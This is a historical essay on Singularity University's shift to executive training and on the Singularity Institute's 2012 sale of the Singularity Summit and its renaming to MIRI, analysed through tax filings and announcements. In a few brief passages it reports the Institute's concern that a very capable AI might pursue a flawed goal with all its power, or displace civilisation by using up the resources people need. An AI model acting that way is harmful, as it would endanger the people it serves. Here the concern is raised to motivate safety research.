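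Todd Eklof, a church minister, spent a week at Singularity University (SU) in November 2018 with more than 90 executives from 34 countries. In *The Singularity and Me* (Eklof, 2018), he compares the trip to a pilgrimage to Stonehenge or Machu Picchu. People who praise SU talk mostly about a change of outlook and much less about skills they learned. SU's front page now quotes an anonymous executive who calls it a "powerful mindset shift".

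The prices show which customers mattered most to SU's income:

| Programme | Length | Fee | Fee per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer course, 2009 | 9 weeks | $25,000 | about $2,800 |
| Summer course, about 2013 | 10 weeks | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| Executive programme, about 2013 | 10 days | $15,000 | $10,500 |
| Executive programme, 2017 | 1 week | $14,000 | $14,000 |

The figures for 2013 come from an archived copy of SU's Wikipedia entry, which gives 80 students a summer, fewer than the 120 SU had wanted for its second year. Forty students paying in full would have brought in $1 million in 2009, as much as Google's gift. If Eklof's 90 classmates paid the 2017 price, SU received about $1.26 million from them in a week. The executive programme could also run several times a year, and SU didn't have to house and feed its students for a whole summer.

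### What students heard about danger from AI

SU's founders knew the argument that AI might be dangerous. Kurzweil had written about it, and Goertzel was on SU's first faculty while he was still the Institute's director of research. It is less clear how much of the argument reached the students. None of the ten fields was named for AI danger. Lecturers could have raised it under AI, future studies, or policy, law and ethics, but the list of fields doesn't show whether any did. The general part of the course left little time for it. If a quarter of the two days on AI went to its dangers, students who didn't choose the subject for their later work spent half a day on it.

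Reports from visitors suggest that the mood was very hopeful. A reporter whose account appeared in the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian found a belief in progress so "hard-wired" that the place at times reminded her of 1950s dreams of flying cars. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was in the audience that day, and the astronaut Buzz Aldrin came later and said the place made him feel he had to do better. Eklof's list of lecture subjects in 2018 includes AI, brain implants, autonomous cars and the rewriting of DNA. He says these technologies are already radically altering the world, a phrase that could cover both good and bad changes.

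SU did address harm. According to Scientific American, its students would consider how to use technologies "to improve, not harm, humanity", and Diamandis had wanted leaders to guide these technologies. The mission, as given in the archived Wikipedia entry, calls them "tools". People do harm with a tool by misusing it or making a mistake, so teaching them to use it better is a sensible remedy.

The Institute worried that a very capable machine might pursue a bad goal, a problem that training users doesn't fix. Even a well-informed chief executive can do little about such a machine unless somebody has already worked out how to give machines good goals. SU's original mission also included helping to develop exponential technologies such as AI. A member of the Institute's staff could reasonably have objected that faster development of AI would leave less time for that work. Goertzel could have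 answered from inside SU that an optimistic builder who knows the dangers is better than one who doesn't.

### From nonprofit to benefit corporation

SU began as a nonprofit. In July 2012 Higher Ed Dive (2012), summarising a Wired report, said that SU's leaders were drawing up plans to turn it into a for-profit company, perhaps by the end of the year. A spokesman said they had not made a final decision, but state records showed that a corporation called Singularity Education Group already existed. According to Orlotti (2018), SU reincorporated under that name in 2013 and kept "Singularity University" as a brand.

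The new company was a benefit corporation, a type that California had recognised only since January 2012. Unlike a nonprofit, which has no owners and must spend any surplus on its mission, a benefit corporation has shareholders and may pay them dividends. But its directors must also pursue a public benefit and consider people other than shareholders in their decisions. Under California law, only the company, its directors and shareholders, and anyone else named in its articles can sue to enforce these duties.

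Wired reported that SU's leaders made the change because they had come to see an opportunity to make money. As a nonprofit, SU also couldn't sell shares to raise money from investors, as a start-up does. SU wanted to share in the companies its students founded, too. According to a second summary by Higher Ed Dive, it tightened its terms in 2012 so that it could demand part-ownership of software that students developed. It could also stop alumni from turning a project into a company if they were not "in good standing" or if the company conflicted with SU's mission.

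Some faculty thought more control would help SU keep up with technological and social change. Others thought it would stop people from sharing ideas, which was supposed to be the point of bringing them together. The second group seems to have had the better argument, at least about the summer course, because a student who expects the school to claim part of an idea has a good reason not to mention it until the course is over.

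SU was expanding at the same time. It bought the news site Singularity Hub in November 2012 and the Summit a month later. In 2013 it also had a programme for start-ups called SU Labs. *A different kind of incubator* (Greenwald, 2013) quotes the programme's director, Gabriel Baldinucci, who said SU would turn away a company that might make a good return but had no value for "humanity's grand challenges". This is SU's best answer to the charge that it had given up its mission for money, but how convincing it is depends on how strictly SU applied the test. Getaround, a company that came out of SU, lets people rent out their cars to one another. This may take some cars off the road, but few people would have called it a grand challenge.

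Danaylov asked whether nonprofit status had served SU's purpose badly, or whether becoming a for-profit company better served "the personal interests of the people running SU". Red Bricks and Mortarboards (2012), a blog by someone at the University of Maryland, treated SU as a clear case of "academic capitalism", in which the claims of institutions, inventors and companies come before the public's. The blog also acknowledged that public universities, including Maryland, were moving the same way as their state funding fell. This weakens the case against SU in particular. SU had charged $25,000 as a nonprofit, so the conversion did not create the barrier to poorer students. The main change was that investors could now own the school and take profits from it.

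From 2015 Google gave SU $1.5 million a year, which for a time let it offer students the summer course for free. Without that money, the course had to compete for staff and attention with executive programmes that earned far more.

### Trouble in 2018 and 2019

In early February 2018 SU announced a $32 million investment from a group that included Boeing. The conversion had made this sort of deal possible. On 15 February Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation under the headline "Silicon Valley's Singularity University Has Some Serious Reality Problems". Orlotti's summary includes an allegation that an instructor had sexually assaulted a former student, and describes financial misconduct, such as an employee making $13,500 of personal purchases on SU's credit cards. Faculty members told Bloomberg that they were frustrated by the company's focus on profit.

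SU's chief executive, Rob Nail, replied within two days. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018), he said that many of the accusations concerned a "predecessor organization" and people who had since left. He corrected three points. He said Google had reduced its funding for the summer course because SU had already decided to postpone and redesign it, and that Google still supported another SU project. He said SU had let 14 staff go because they had no work during the redesign, and that outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices compliant.

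Nail agreed that Google had cut its support and that 14 people had lost their jobs. He disputed only which came first, which matters to SU's reputation but made no difference to the outcome for the students. His appeal to a predecessor organisation is also weak, because he was in charge before the conversion. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* reports that he had run SU for eight years when he left in November 2019. Today SU gives its starting date as 2008 and says that its mission "has not changed since", and it can't fairly claim that continuity while also disowning the earlier organisation.

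A Slashdot item relaying a Bloomberg report describes more staff cuts and calls the previous few years an extended decline. SU also left the NASA site in 2019 and moved its headquarters to Santa Clara.

### SU in 2026

SU is now mainly a company that trains executives. It offers a five-day programme in Silicon Valley, custom courses for companies, and a three-day course on biotechnology, but no longer the long summer course. The summer course did more for grand challenges than any other part of SU, so its disappearance gives some support to the critics of 2012. But the loss of Google's money may explain the disappearance just as well as the pursuit of profit does, and a nonprofit SU might have closed altogether.

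Singularity University lists its income as fees from programmes, events and digital memberships, and contributions from partners and investors. It has also begun selling online courses for people who can't attend in person. In a Singularity University release introducing the courses, Venus Ranieri, a vice-president, cited the founding belief that "technology, collaboration and bold thinking" can solve the world's most complex problems. This is close to what Kurzweil said in 2009, but adds collaboration and bold thinking to technology.

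AI was once one of ten fields taught at SU and is now central to much of the teaching. SU's AI Bootcamp 2026 covers adopting AI, governing it, and using agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Singularity University lists the bootcamp alongside a third annual Singularity Summit in Madrid. Nail has returned as one of the experts on AI. SU's five-day programme in October 2026 devotes its last two days to turning "exponential thinking" into practical strategies. According to TechSmart, the partner company in South Africa has built a year-long programme around AI. Managers attend one day in each of four phases between July 2026 and June 2027, and the second phase covers strategy and governance.

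Governance in these courses appears to mean the rules a company sets for its own use of AI. A bank that lets an agent move money needs such rules, and its managers are the right people to learn about them. These rules cannot replace the research the Institute wanted, because a bank has no say over what goals a developer gives its most capable models. One speaker in the April 2026 programme came closer to that question. Singularity University introduced Tricia Wang as the head of Advanced AI Society, a company building ways to verify the security of AI systems so that people can trust them.

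## Why the Institute sold the Summit and changed its name

According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Singularity University approached the Singularity Institute in late 2011 about buying the Summit, and the deal closed in December 2012. A few months before the approach, the Institute had published a strategic plan to keep and expand the Summit, so it had not been looking for a buyer. Its reasons for accepting had to do with its view of its mission, which had been changing since 2000.

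### The mission in the tax filings

American charities state their main purpose in their annual tax returns. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* traces the Institute's wording, partly from those returns. ("Artificial general intelligence" means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.)

| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000 to 2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
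| From May 2007 | "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 2010 to 2012 | To develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, support a research community for it, and otherwise improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| From 2013 | To ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research, public awareness and advice, and by building such an intelligence "as necessary" |

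In the earliest version, the Institute planned to build the machine itself. Yudkowsky wrote in the same spirit in 2001, though he added that the Institute was also starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". By 2010 the Institute wanted to work out the theory, a job for mathematicians as much as for programmers, and to help other people do the same. From 2013 its task was to see that the result was good, whoever created the machine, and it would build one itself only if it had to.

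Most of this change came before the sale. In January 2013 MIRI told supporters that its mission "of course, remains the same", and gave it as "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) stated the mission in the same words, so MIRI's claim matched what the Institute had told the public, although the Institute's tax return for 2012 still used the older wording.

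None of the four versions mentions a conference. Raising awareness became a stated purpose in the return for 2013, the first year since 2005 in which the Institute had no Summit to raise awareness.

### Movement-building and research

Luke Muehlhauser explained the sale to supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*. He wrote that for twelve years the Institute had "largely focused on movement-building" through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. Such work brings in supporters and candidates for research jobs, but does not itself produce research results that others can check.

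That October the Institute ran the Summit for several hundred people. In November Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent a week at its Berkeley office working on one problem in Friendly AI. An AI that rewrites itself has to reason about its own reasoning, but logicians have known since the 1930s that a logical system in which every statement is either true or false runs into paradoxes when it is used to describe which of its own statements are true.

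The four let the system assign probabilities instead. In their scheme, whenever the system gives a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it also assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between a and b. Its information about its own probabilities can be as precise as desired but never exact, and this small gap is enough to avoid the paradox. In MIRI's *March Newsletter*, Muehlhauser described this as apparently the first definition of truth "expressive enough for use in reflective reasoning". The participants had not yet applied it to Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent system from proving that its own proofs can always be trusted. They guessed that the week was worth one to three papers, which gives an idea of the research Muehlhauser wanted to fund with the money from the Summit.

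"Twelve years" of movement-building is an exaggeration. The first Summit was in 2006 and LessWrong opened in 2009. Before that, the Institute spent much of its effort on plans for a seed AI and a programming language to write it in. These attempts at research and engineering failed. Open Philanthropy says more cautiously that "for several years" the Institute mainly explained the problems of AI safety to other people. Calling the whole period movement-building made those years look like preparation for the change of 2013.

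Muehlhauser declared the result "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He argued that the community was now large enough to contain qualified researchers, and that the Institute only needed the money to pay them. But in that month's fundraising appeal, MIRI promised to "try hard to recruit enough top-level math talent" to launch a Friendly AI team, which suggests that suitable people were still scarce.

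### What the Institute planned in August 2011

The Singularity Institute's strategic plan, which Michael Vassar signed as president, had three strategies: solve research problems in Friendly AI, find people and money, and run the Institute better. The Summit came under the second. It was "beginning to yield a profit", and the Institute wanted corporate sponsors for it and perhaps a version in Australia, provided the foreign events could pay for themselves.

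The Institute wanted a new organisation to take over its rationality training, which included two courses in 2011, the Rationality Minicamp and the Rationality Boot Camp, so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI. So by the summer of 2011 it had already decided to narrow its work but keep the Summit. However, the plan lists the conference last among its four priorities for 2011 and 2012, behind research, outreach and better management.

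The plan also shows how little the Institute could do on its existing income. If donations stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality before returning to Friendly AI, and the Institute would invite four to eight more research associates. To hire two more full-time researchers, it needed another $500,000, which would also pay for prizes and a two-week summer school for mathematics olympiad students. It also wanted lines of credit to cover "recurring cash-flow pinches" when it had to make payroll and rent event spaces. Conference organizers have to book a hall long before most people buy tickets, so the Summit could make a profit over the year and still leave the Institute short of cash in the spring.

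Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. He later said that he had found the organisation inefficient, and many of his changes were ordinary good management. In 2012 the Institute built its first full database of donors, started a regular newsletter and began to record what each major project cost and what benefit the staff expected from it. With these records, somebody was bound to ask whether a yearly conference was the best use of the staff's time. Muehlhauser also took over just as SU approached the Institute, so the decision fell to a director who had not built the Summit.

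### Holden Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends those it thinks do the most good. He questioned the Institute's staff in February 2011. In an exchange from that month, which Open Philanthropy has published, the questioner, presumably Karnofsky, agrees that a hostile AI could destroy humanity and that building a friendly one first would be "astronomically beneficial", but he doubts that the Institute's work would help achieve this. He admits to knowing very little about AI, so he looks at how better-informed people treat the Institute's arguments, and finds that most ignore them or disagree. Many impressive people were loosely connected with the Institute, for instance as Summit speakers, but few endorsed its mission.

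This was awkward for an organisation that put famous names on stage every year. Douglas Hofstadter's appearance at the Summit showed donors that he was willing to speak there, but a careful donor wanted to know whether he agreed with the Institute.

Karnofsky published a full critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He advised against donating to the Institute as it then was, and he had three main objections to its ideas:

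1. Suppose that someone builds a very powerful AI to maximise a theory of good goals. If the theory is slightly wrong, the AI will still pursue it with all its power, and nobody can safely test the theory beforehand.
2. The Institute had neglected "tool" AI. A map program works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An advanced AI might work in the same way, without acting on any goal of its own.
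3. The Institute's account of how disaster would come about needed many separate claims to be true together, so the whole was less probable than it sounded.

He criticised the organisation just as strongly, for having few impressive supporters and publishing few papers. He thought its staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or its theory, such as blog posts, rationality training and Yudkowsky's popular books.

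Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky on tool AI in June. He argued that a map program is safe because its aim, a short journey, is simple to state and the driver can see whether the route makes sense. A program that planned a cure for cancer or the running of an economy would have to search through plans too complicated for a person to check and pick whichever scored best. The user would be trusting the scoring, and making the scoring trustworthy is the problem of Friendly AI. This is a good argument against the hope that tools make the problem disappear, but a weaker answer to Karnofsky's complaint that the Institute should already have dealt with the option in print.

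In July, Muehlhauser replied to the criticism of how the Institute had been run. He accepted much of it and argued that the Institute was improving fast. By the end of the year he had some evidence. He reported that the Institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, though some of them had slipped to 2013. Karnofsky's view of the Institute also changed. In 2016, MIRI received a grant from Open Philanthropy, which he led and which had grown out of GiveWell.

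### The Center for Applied Rationality

The 2011 plan had called for a new organisation, which became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR teaches people to reason and make decisions better, using what psychologists have learned about common mistakes. Its organisers had called it the Rationality Group until the spring of 2012. Anna Salamon, who had presented the Institute's case at the 2009 Summit, left her research post to run it.

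Separating CFAR from the Institute took most of a year. In the summer of 2012 the Institute was still raising money for both. MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) reports that the summer drive collected $300,000, half of it from matching donors, and Muehlhauser told supporters that their gifts would help to finish launching CFAR and build a larger research team. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) lists the CFAR launch and the coming Summit among the month's main work. CFAR ran five workshops that year, including one for entrepreneurs and a camp for mathematically gifted teenagers. By January 2013 it was a separate charity, and Muehlhauser said it ran entirely on its own funding. The Center for Applied Rationality's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2013 confirms that it was reporting separately. It was slightly less independent than he suggested, because MIRI granted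 it $20,000 in 2014.

### How far these things led to the sale

SU approached the Institute months before Karnofsky published his critique, so the critique can't have prompted the sale, though it may have made the sale easier to accept. Selling the conference would give the Institute money for research and remove an activity that wasn't research, both of which partly answered his complaint about how the staff spent their time. But Muehlhauser did not mention the critique when he explained the sale, and nine months before it was published the Institute had already announced that it wanted to concentrate on Friendly AI.

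CFAR is better evidence of the Institute's thinking, because it shows that the Institute was willing to hand a successful activity to another organisation. Once rationality training had moved to CFAR, the Summit was the Institute's largest remaining activity outside research. In December Muehlhauser presented the two departures to supporters as parts of one transition.

The Institute was also under practical pressure to sell because it had lost the people who ran the conference. Muehlhauser credited Vassar and Amy Willey with building the Summit into what it was. Vassar had resigned before SU's approach or at about the same time (Muehlhauser wrote in January 2013 that Vassar had left "more than one year ago"). Willey, who organised the Summits of 2010, 2011 and 2012, married and moved to Michigan towards the end of 2012. Without the sale, the Institute would have had to find a new producer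 for 2013 while it was trying to hire mathematicians.

SU's offer seems to have been the deciding cause of the sale. In August 2011 the Institute had a profitable conference that it liked, but it wanted to hire researchers it couldn't afford. SU offered to buy the conference, which would give the Institute money to hire them. If SU had not asked, the Institute would probably have held a Summit in 2013, perhaps a smaller one.

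### The terms

Singularity University (2012) announced the purchase on 6 December 2012. Neither side seems to have published the contract, so the only sources for its terms are this release and what the Institute told its supporters.

SU took over the conference and said it would expand the event around its own eight fields of study, which included energy, medicine, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design. AI shared one field with robotics, whereas in 2007 the Summit's full title had been about AI. Rob Nail, SU's chief executive, called the conference a "valuable asset" for SU's teaching and network. He also said SU was proud to support serious research on the implications of AI, and that the Institute was well respected for it.

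SU also bought the Singularity Institute's brand, "including the singularity.org domain", which the Institute had not owned for long. In July 2011 the Institute had pointed the domain to its list of common questions about the singularity, and in 2012 it relaunched its main website there. The *Timeline* says the main site moved away from singularity.org in the spring of 2012, and interprets this as a sign that the Institute was giving up advocacy. That must be a mistake, since the MIRI appeal lists the relaunch of Singularity.org as a 2012 achievement and the staff were still working from the site in January 2013.

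The Institute had to change its name because it had sold the brand. According to the release, it would carry on "under a new brand to be determined", so it had agreed to give up its name before choosing another. Muehlhauser said the change would prevent confusion between the two organisations. He also said the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the Institute set out to study "the science and ethics of self-improving artificial intelligence". He was implying that most people now took the word in Kurzweil's sense.

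The promise that the Institute would "remain as co-producers of the Singularity Summit in some succeeding years" did not specify how many years, what a co-producer would do or who would choose the speakers. It reassured supporters who were fond of the Summit, but it would have been very hard to enforce.

The Institute told its donors that most of the money from SU would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" and would not pay for daily operations. The fund was probably the Institute's decision and not part of the deal, since SU's release has only a general remark by Muehlhauser that the money would help the research programme to grow. The Institute had good reason to stress the point, because its winter fundraising drive began on 6 December, the day the sale was announced, and donors who had just read about the sale might well have concluded that it didn't need their money. Even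 so, the Institute had to extend the drive from 5 to 20 January before it reached its target of $115,000, which matching donors doubled.

### The price

Neither organisation announced the price, which Muehlhauser described only as "a sizable chunk of funding". The Institute's tax returns give a strong clue. The table shows four years of figures from those returns, as republished by the American news organisation ProPublica in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

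| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | $664,211 | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 | $1,237,556 |
| Income from programmes, mainly the Summit until 2012 | $282,134 | $295,086 | $1,203 | $6,794 |
| Sales of assets | $0 | $332,324 | $365,806 | −$129,329 |
| Total spending | $955,744 | $1,314,099 | $702,093 | $947,787 |
| Surplus or deficit | −$9,388 | $319,847 | $1,020,290 | $180,058 |

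The Institute reported no gains from selling assets in 2010 or 2011, but reported $332,324 in 2012, the year of the deal. The extract from the return doesn't name what was sold, but the Summit and the brand are the obvious candidates. A gain is the sale price minus the asset's value in the accounts. Because the Institute had built the conference itself, that value would have been little or nothing, so the gain should be close to what SU paid that year.

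The 2013 figure may include a second instalment from SU, because until 2014 MIRI used cash accounting, which records money when it arrives. But it may also include profit from selling the large sum in cryptocurrency that Jed McCaleb gave MIRI that year, which would go on the same line. SU therefore probably paid at least about $330,000, and possibly as much as $700,000 over two years. Anyone who wants the exact sum could check MIRI's full returns and accountants' reports for 2012 and 2013, which it publishes.

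The Institute did not publish the Summit's profit, so it is hard to judge whether this was a good price. If the Institute kept a fifth of the 2012 programme income as profit, or about $59,000, then $332,324 was between five and six years of profit paid at once, and $698,130, the total for both years, was almost twelve. The buyer also took on the risk that the conference would fail. On those figures the Institute did well, especially as it was losing the organiser.

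Without the $332,324 from the sale, the Institute would have ended 2012, its best year for donations, with a deficit of about $12,500.

### From Singularity Institute to MIRI

The Institute announced its new name on 30 January 2013, about eight weeks after the sale. In the announcement, MIRI gave its agreement with SU as the reason for the change. MIRI expected some people to complain that "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" didn't describe its work in any detail, but said its market research had found this to be an advantage. Researchers had said that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and that a name should allow for changes in an organisation's work. Muehlhauser cited the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory as examples of broad names. The new name was also easy to spell and say, and it suited the shift to technical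 research. Somebody else already owned miri.org, so the website went to intelligence.org.

The remark about partisan names suggests that the change was useful to the Institute as well as compulsory. The Institute now wanted to hire mathematicians, and a mathematician with a university career could put "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" on a CV without having to explain the singularity to a hiring committee. The full old name, the Singularity Institute *for Artificial Intelligence*, had also been misleading for about ten years. It made sense in 2000, when Yudkowsky wanted AI as soon as possible.

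Supporters who commented online mostly approved, and some described the confusion. Someone at the Institute had told a correspondent that SU had bought the Summit from them, and received a reply offering a product "now that you have acquired the Singularity Summit". Another commenter said that when he mentioned the Institute in a pub, anyone who knew the word "singularity" said "ah, Kurzweil!" A few disliked losing the old name, and one doubted whether the change was worth whatever SU had paid. Someone also found that a search for "Miri" returned a *Star Trek* episode, which the staff said they hadn't known about, in which children won't believe that a deadly plague threatens them too.

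Opinion on the sale itself was more divided. According to the *Timeline*, Joshua Fox, one of the Institute's research associates, praised the sale because it would let the Institute concentrate on AI safety. Others worried that the Summit's concern with the long-term future would get lost in SU's broader programme. Fox was close to the Institute, so his approval was unsurprising. But the critics' worry had an obvious problem, because the Institute's own programme had been very broad since 2008.

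### What became of the promises

MIRI changed its name and moved from its old address on time. It had promised a new website by 5 March 2013 and launched it in February.

The co-production seems never to have happened. MIRI's list of Summit talks ends in 2012, and its programme income fell from $295,086 that year to $1,203 in 2013. The fall in income isn't conclusive, because a co-producer might leave the ticket money to its partner, but the account of MIRI's outreach in its 2014 return doesn't mention a Summit either. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of that return, quotes MIRI as saying that it "continued to reduce its outreach efforts" to direct more resources to research. MIRI still published *Smarter Than Us*, a book for general readers, and gave press interviews. Its staff also gave four talks at a gathering of more than 100 effective altruists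 and held a launch party for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

SU went on using the Summit's name for a series of its own events in various countries, and now often calls itself "Singularity". The yearly meeting at which Kurzweil and Yudkowsky shared a stage was last held in San Francisco in October 2012. According to the *Timeline*, EA Global, the main conference of the effective altruists, eventually took over the Summit's concern with the long-term future.

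The staff who had worked on the conference soon left, which may be why nobody pursued the co-production. The departures appear to have been friendly. Willey did not return in 2013. Michael Anissimov, the media director, left that January but continued to volunteer. MIRI attributed his departure to the sale and a change in communications strategy. Vassar was still on MIRI's board in 2014, by which time he had founded MetaMed, a company that researched medical treatments for individual patients.

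The fund is the hardest promise to check, because MIRI does not seem to have published an account of it. MIRI's returns show that its total spending fell by 47 per cent between 2012, the last year of the Summit, and 2013, the first year of its "pivot to research". Some of the fall came from no longer paying for the conference and CFAR's work, which had gone elsewhere, but the wages of executives and other staff also fell, from about $428,000 to $301,000. MIRI spent only 41 per cent of its income in 2013 and put aside just over $1 million, so even if all its spending had gone on research, it could hardly have needed the fund that year.

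Because the fund was for researchers, it was reasonable to save the money until the right people turned up. MIRI ran more workshops in 2013. In 2014 it hired two full-time research fellows, published 14 technical papers and reports, and supported more than ten local groups that studied its problems. The $681,566 in "temporarily restricted" assets on the 2014 balance sheet can't be identified with the fund, although it is close to the total of the two years' asset sales. Charities use that heading for money that donors have restricted, and SU's money was payment for a purchase.

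The wage bill is a better guide. Pay for non-executive staff rose from $80,257 in 2013 to $253,532 in 2014 and $430,777 in 2015. Not all of these staff were researchers, and by then MIRI also had large new donors. The money from SU may have paid for part of this growth, but probably a year or more after the sale.

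## Whether the separation was an ideological split

In the strict sense, an ideological split happens when two parties part because they disagree and then stop cooperating. This definition excludes much of what people loosely call a split. The Summit's speakers disagreed for seven years but kept appearing together. When CFAR separated from the Institute in 2012, there was no known quarrel, and MIRI was still funding it two years later.

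The Institute and SU did stop cooperating. They seem not to have held a joint Summit after 2012, and no other shared project replaced it. They also disagreed about AI. Kurzweil expected it to acquire good goals in the ordinary course of development, and the Institute did not. Whether they parted because of that disagreement is an open question.

### Four explanations

Three other explanations fit at least some of the facts. The sale may have been a brand deal between organisations whose names people confused. It may have been a division of labour, with SU taking the outreach and the Institute the research. Or the Institute may have come to find the word "Singularity" embarrassing and wanted to distance itself from it.

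| If the reason was | One would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| An ideological split | Signs of a quarrel before the sale, donors taking sides, no plans to work together | No known quarrel. Donors stayed. The two planned joint Summits but did not hold them. |
| A brand deal | Outsiders mixing up the two, and a new name soon after the sale | Both happened, but the Institute could have changed its name and kept the conference. |
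| A division of labour | More research at the Institute, SU doing outreach for both, regular contact | The Institute turned to research. SU promoted its own subjects, and contact lapsed. |
| Escape from a label | Attempts to drop the word before SU made its offer | The new name dropped the word, but the Institute had been building its website around it. |

The main problem with the ideological explanation is timing. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky already disagreed about the danger of AI at the first Summit in 2006, and they went on sharing a stage. Their disagreement lasted through seven conferences, so it can't explain why the arrangement ended after the seventh unless it had worsened, and there is no sign of that in what either side published at the time. Other things had changed: SU had made an offer, the Institute had a new director who wanted to pay for research, and the people who ran the conference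 were leaving.

The friendly tone of both announcements is weak evidence against an ideological split. Two organisations that had fallen out would probably have announced a sale politely too, since one wanted to sell tickets and the other was starting a fundraising drive that day. The promise of joint Summits is slightly stronger evidence, because nobody had to make it. Singularity University's release credited the Institute with founding the Summit, then a few paragraphs later said that Kurzweil and Thiel had founded it. If the second account is right, the Institute was selling the conference to an organisation led by one of the conference's founders, which would be odd if the Institute saw that organisation as an opponent.

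The Singularity Institute was blunter with its own supporters. In the newsletter announcing the sale, it warned that an advanced AI might displace civilisation as a side effect of using up the carbon, oxygen and physical space that people need. It also claimed to have argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI was an existential risk. By Yudkowsky's own account this is wrong, because he had no such worry in 2000. Anyone who read both documents in December 2012 could see the disagreement with Kurzweil, though neither side gave it as a reason for the sale.

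The same newsletter has an example of how the Institute treated people it disagreed with. Bill Hibbard had attacked its plans and its contempt for regulation in 2006, but in 2012 it gave him a $1,000 prize for a paper on avoiding unintended behaviour in AI and made him a research associate. The comparison with Kurzweil is imperfect, because Hibbard shared the Institute's fear of AI and so was closer to it, but the prize suggests that the Institute wasn't purging dissenters.

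Donors did not split along ideological lines either. Thiel, whose interests covered both sides, kept giving to MIRI after the sale. Rob Zahra, one of the three largest donors of 2007, helped fund the matching drive that opened on the day of the sale. Thiel's giving shows only how he saw the change, and he says he didn't notice a change of outlook until 2015. Still, if the Institute had broken with the hopeful side in 2012, its most prominent hopeful donor should have been among the first to notice.

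Brand confusion explains the change of name well. Staff reported that almost every journalist they dealt with confused the two organisations, and MIRI (2013) said outright that it had agreed to a new name to prevent this. One supporter remarked that anyone who insists on a gigantic difference between two bodies with similar names risks sounding like the People's Front of Judea, the Monty Python splinter group that hates its nearly identical rivals most of all. But confusion over names doesn't explain why the Institute gave up the Summit, since it could have renamed itself in 2009 and kept running the conference.

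The Institute's own account comes closest to describing a division of labour. In the renaming announcement, MIRI wrote of "a singular focus on research" now that CFAR had its rationality work and SU had the Summit. MIRI treated the two departures alike, and nobody regards CFAR's as a quarrel. CFAR, however, trained people in the kind of reasoning that the Institute wanted in its recruits, as the Institute had planned. SU planned to rebuild the Summit around its own fields of study, from energy to design, and did not undertake to warn anybody about AI. The Institute was specialising, but it and SU were not dividing a shared task.

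Some supporters thought the word "singularity" sounded pseudoscientific, and researchers had warned MIRI against names that seemed partisan. MIRI cited the Institute for Advanced Study and MIT's AI laboratory among its models for the new name, which suggests it wanted to be associated with institutions like these. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, relations with AI researchers and effective altruists improved under Muehlhauser. But the Institute had relaunched its main website at singularity.org in 2012, which would have been a strange choice if it was desperate to escape the word. MIRI also said its staff and supporters had "positive associations" with the old name. A better reputation among academics therefore seems to have been more a benefit of the deal than a motive for it.

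The separation was a trade between organisations that valued different things, not an ideological split. The brand deal explains the name, and the wish to specialise explains the sale. But disagreement about AI contributed indirectly, because it was part of the reason the Institute and SU wanted different things and could make a deal. If the Institute had shared Kurzweil's view that AI would turn out well because people would merge with it, it would not have needed mathematicians or the money to hire them. If SU had shared the Institute's view, a conference that attracted executives would have seemed a worse use of money than research.

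### The case that they are one movement

Some critics think the question hardly matters, because on their view Kurzweil and Yudkowsky belong to the same movement and always have. The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in 2024. The acronym stands for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- transhumanism
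- extropianism, the libertarian transhumanism of the 1990s mailing lists
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, the hope that people merged with machines will spread through the universe
- rationalism, the community around LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, mainly argues that the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It adds that many people in the movement keep that tradition's discriminatory attitudes while using the language of safety to evade accountability. Globaia, which summarises the paper for general readers, says the claim concerns the ideologies behind the race to AGI, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to those ideologies.

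Part of Torres's evidence is the shared history of the people and organisations involved. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, written after Becker's 2025 book, Torres describes Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as the two most influential singularitarians, both active among the extropians. Torres adds that Yudkowsky's institute hired Goertzel, who wrote the manifesto of modern cosmism, and that the Summit brought DeepMind its first money from Thiel. These facts are mostly right, and if anything, the two organisations overlapped more than Torres's argument requires.

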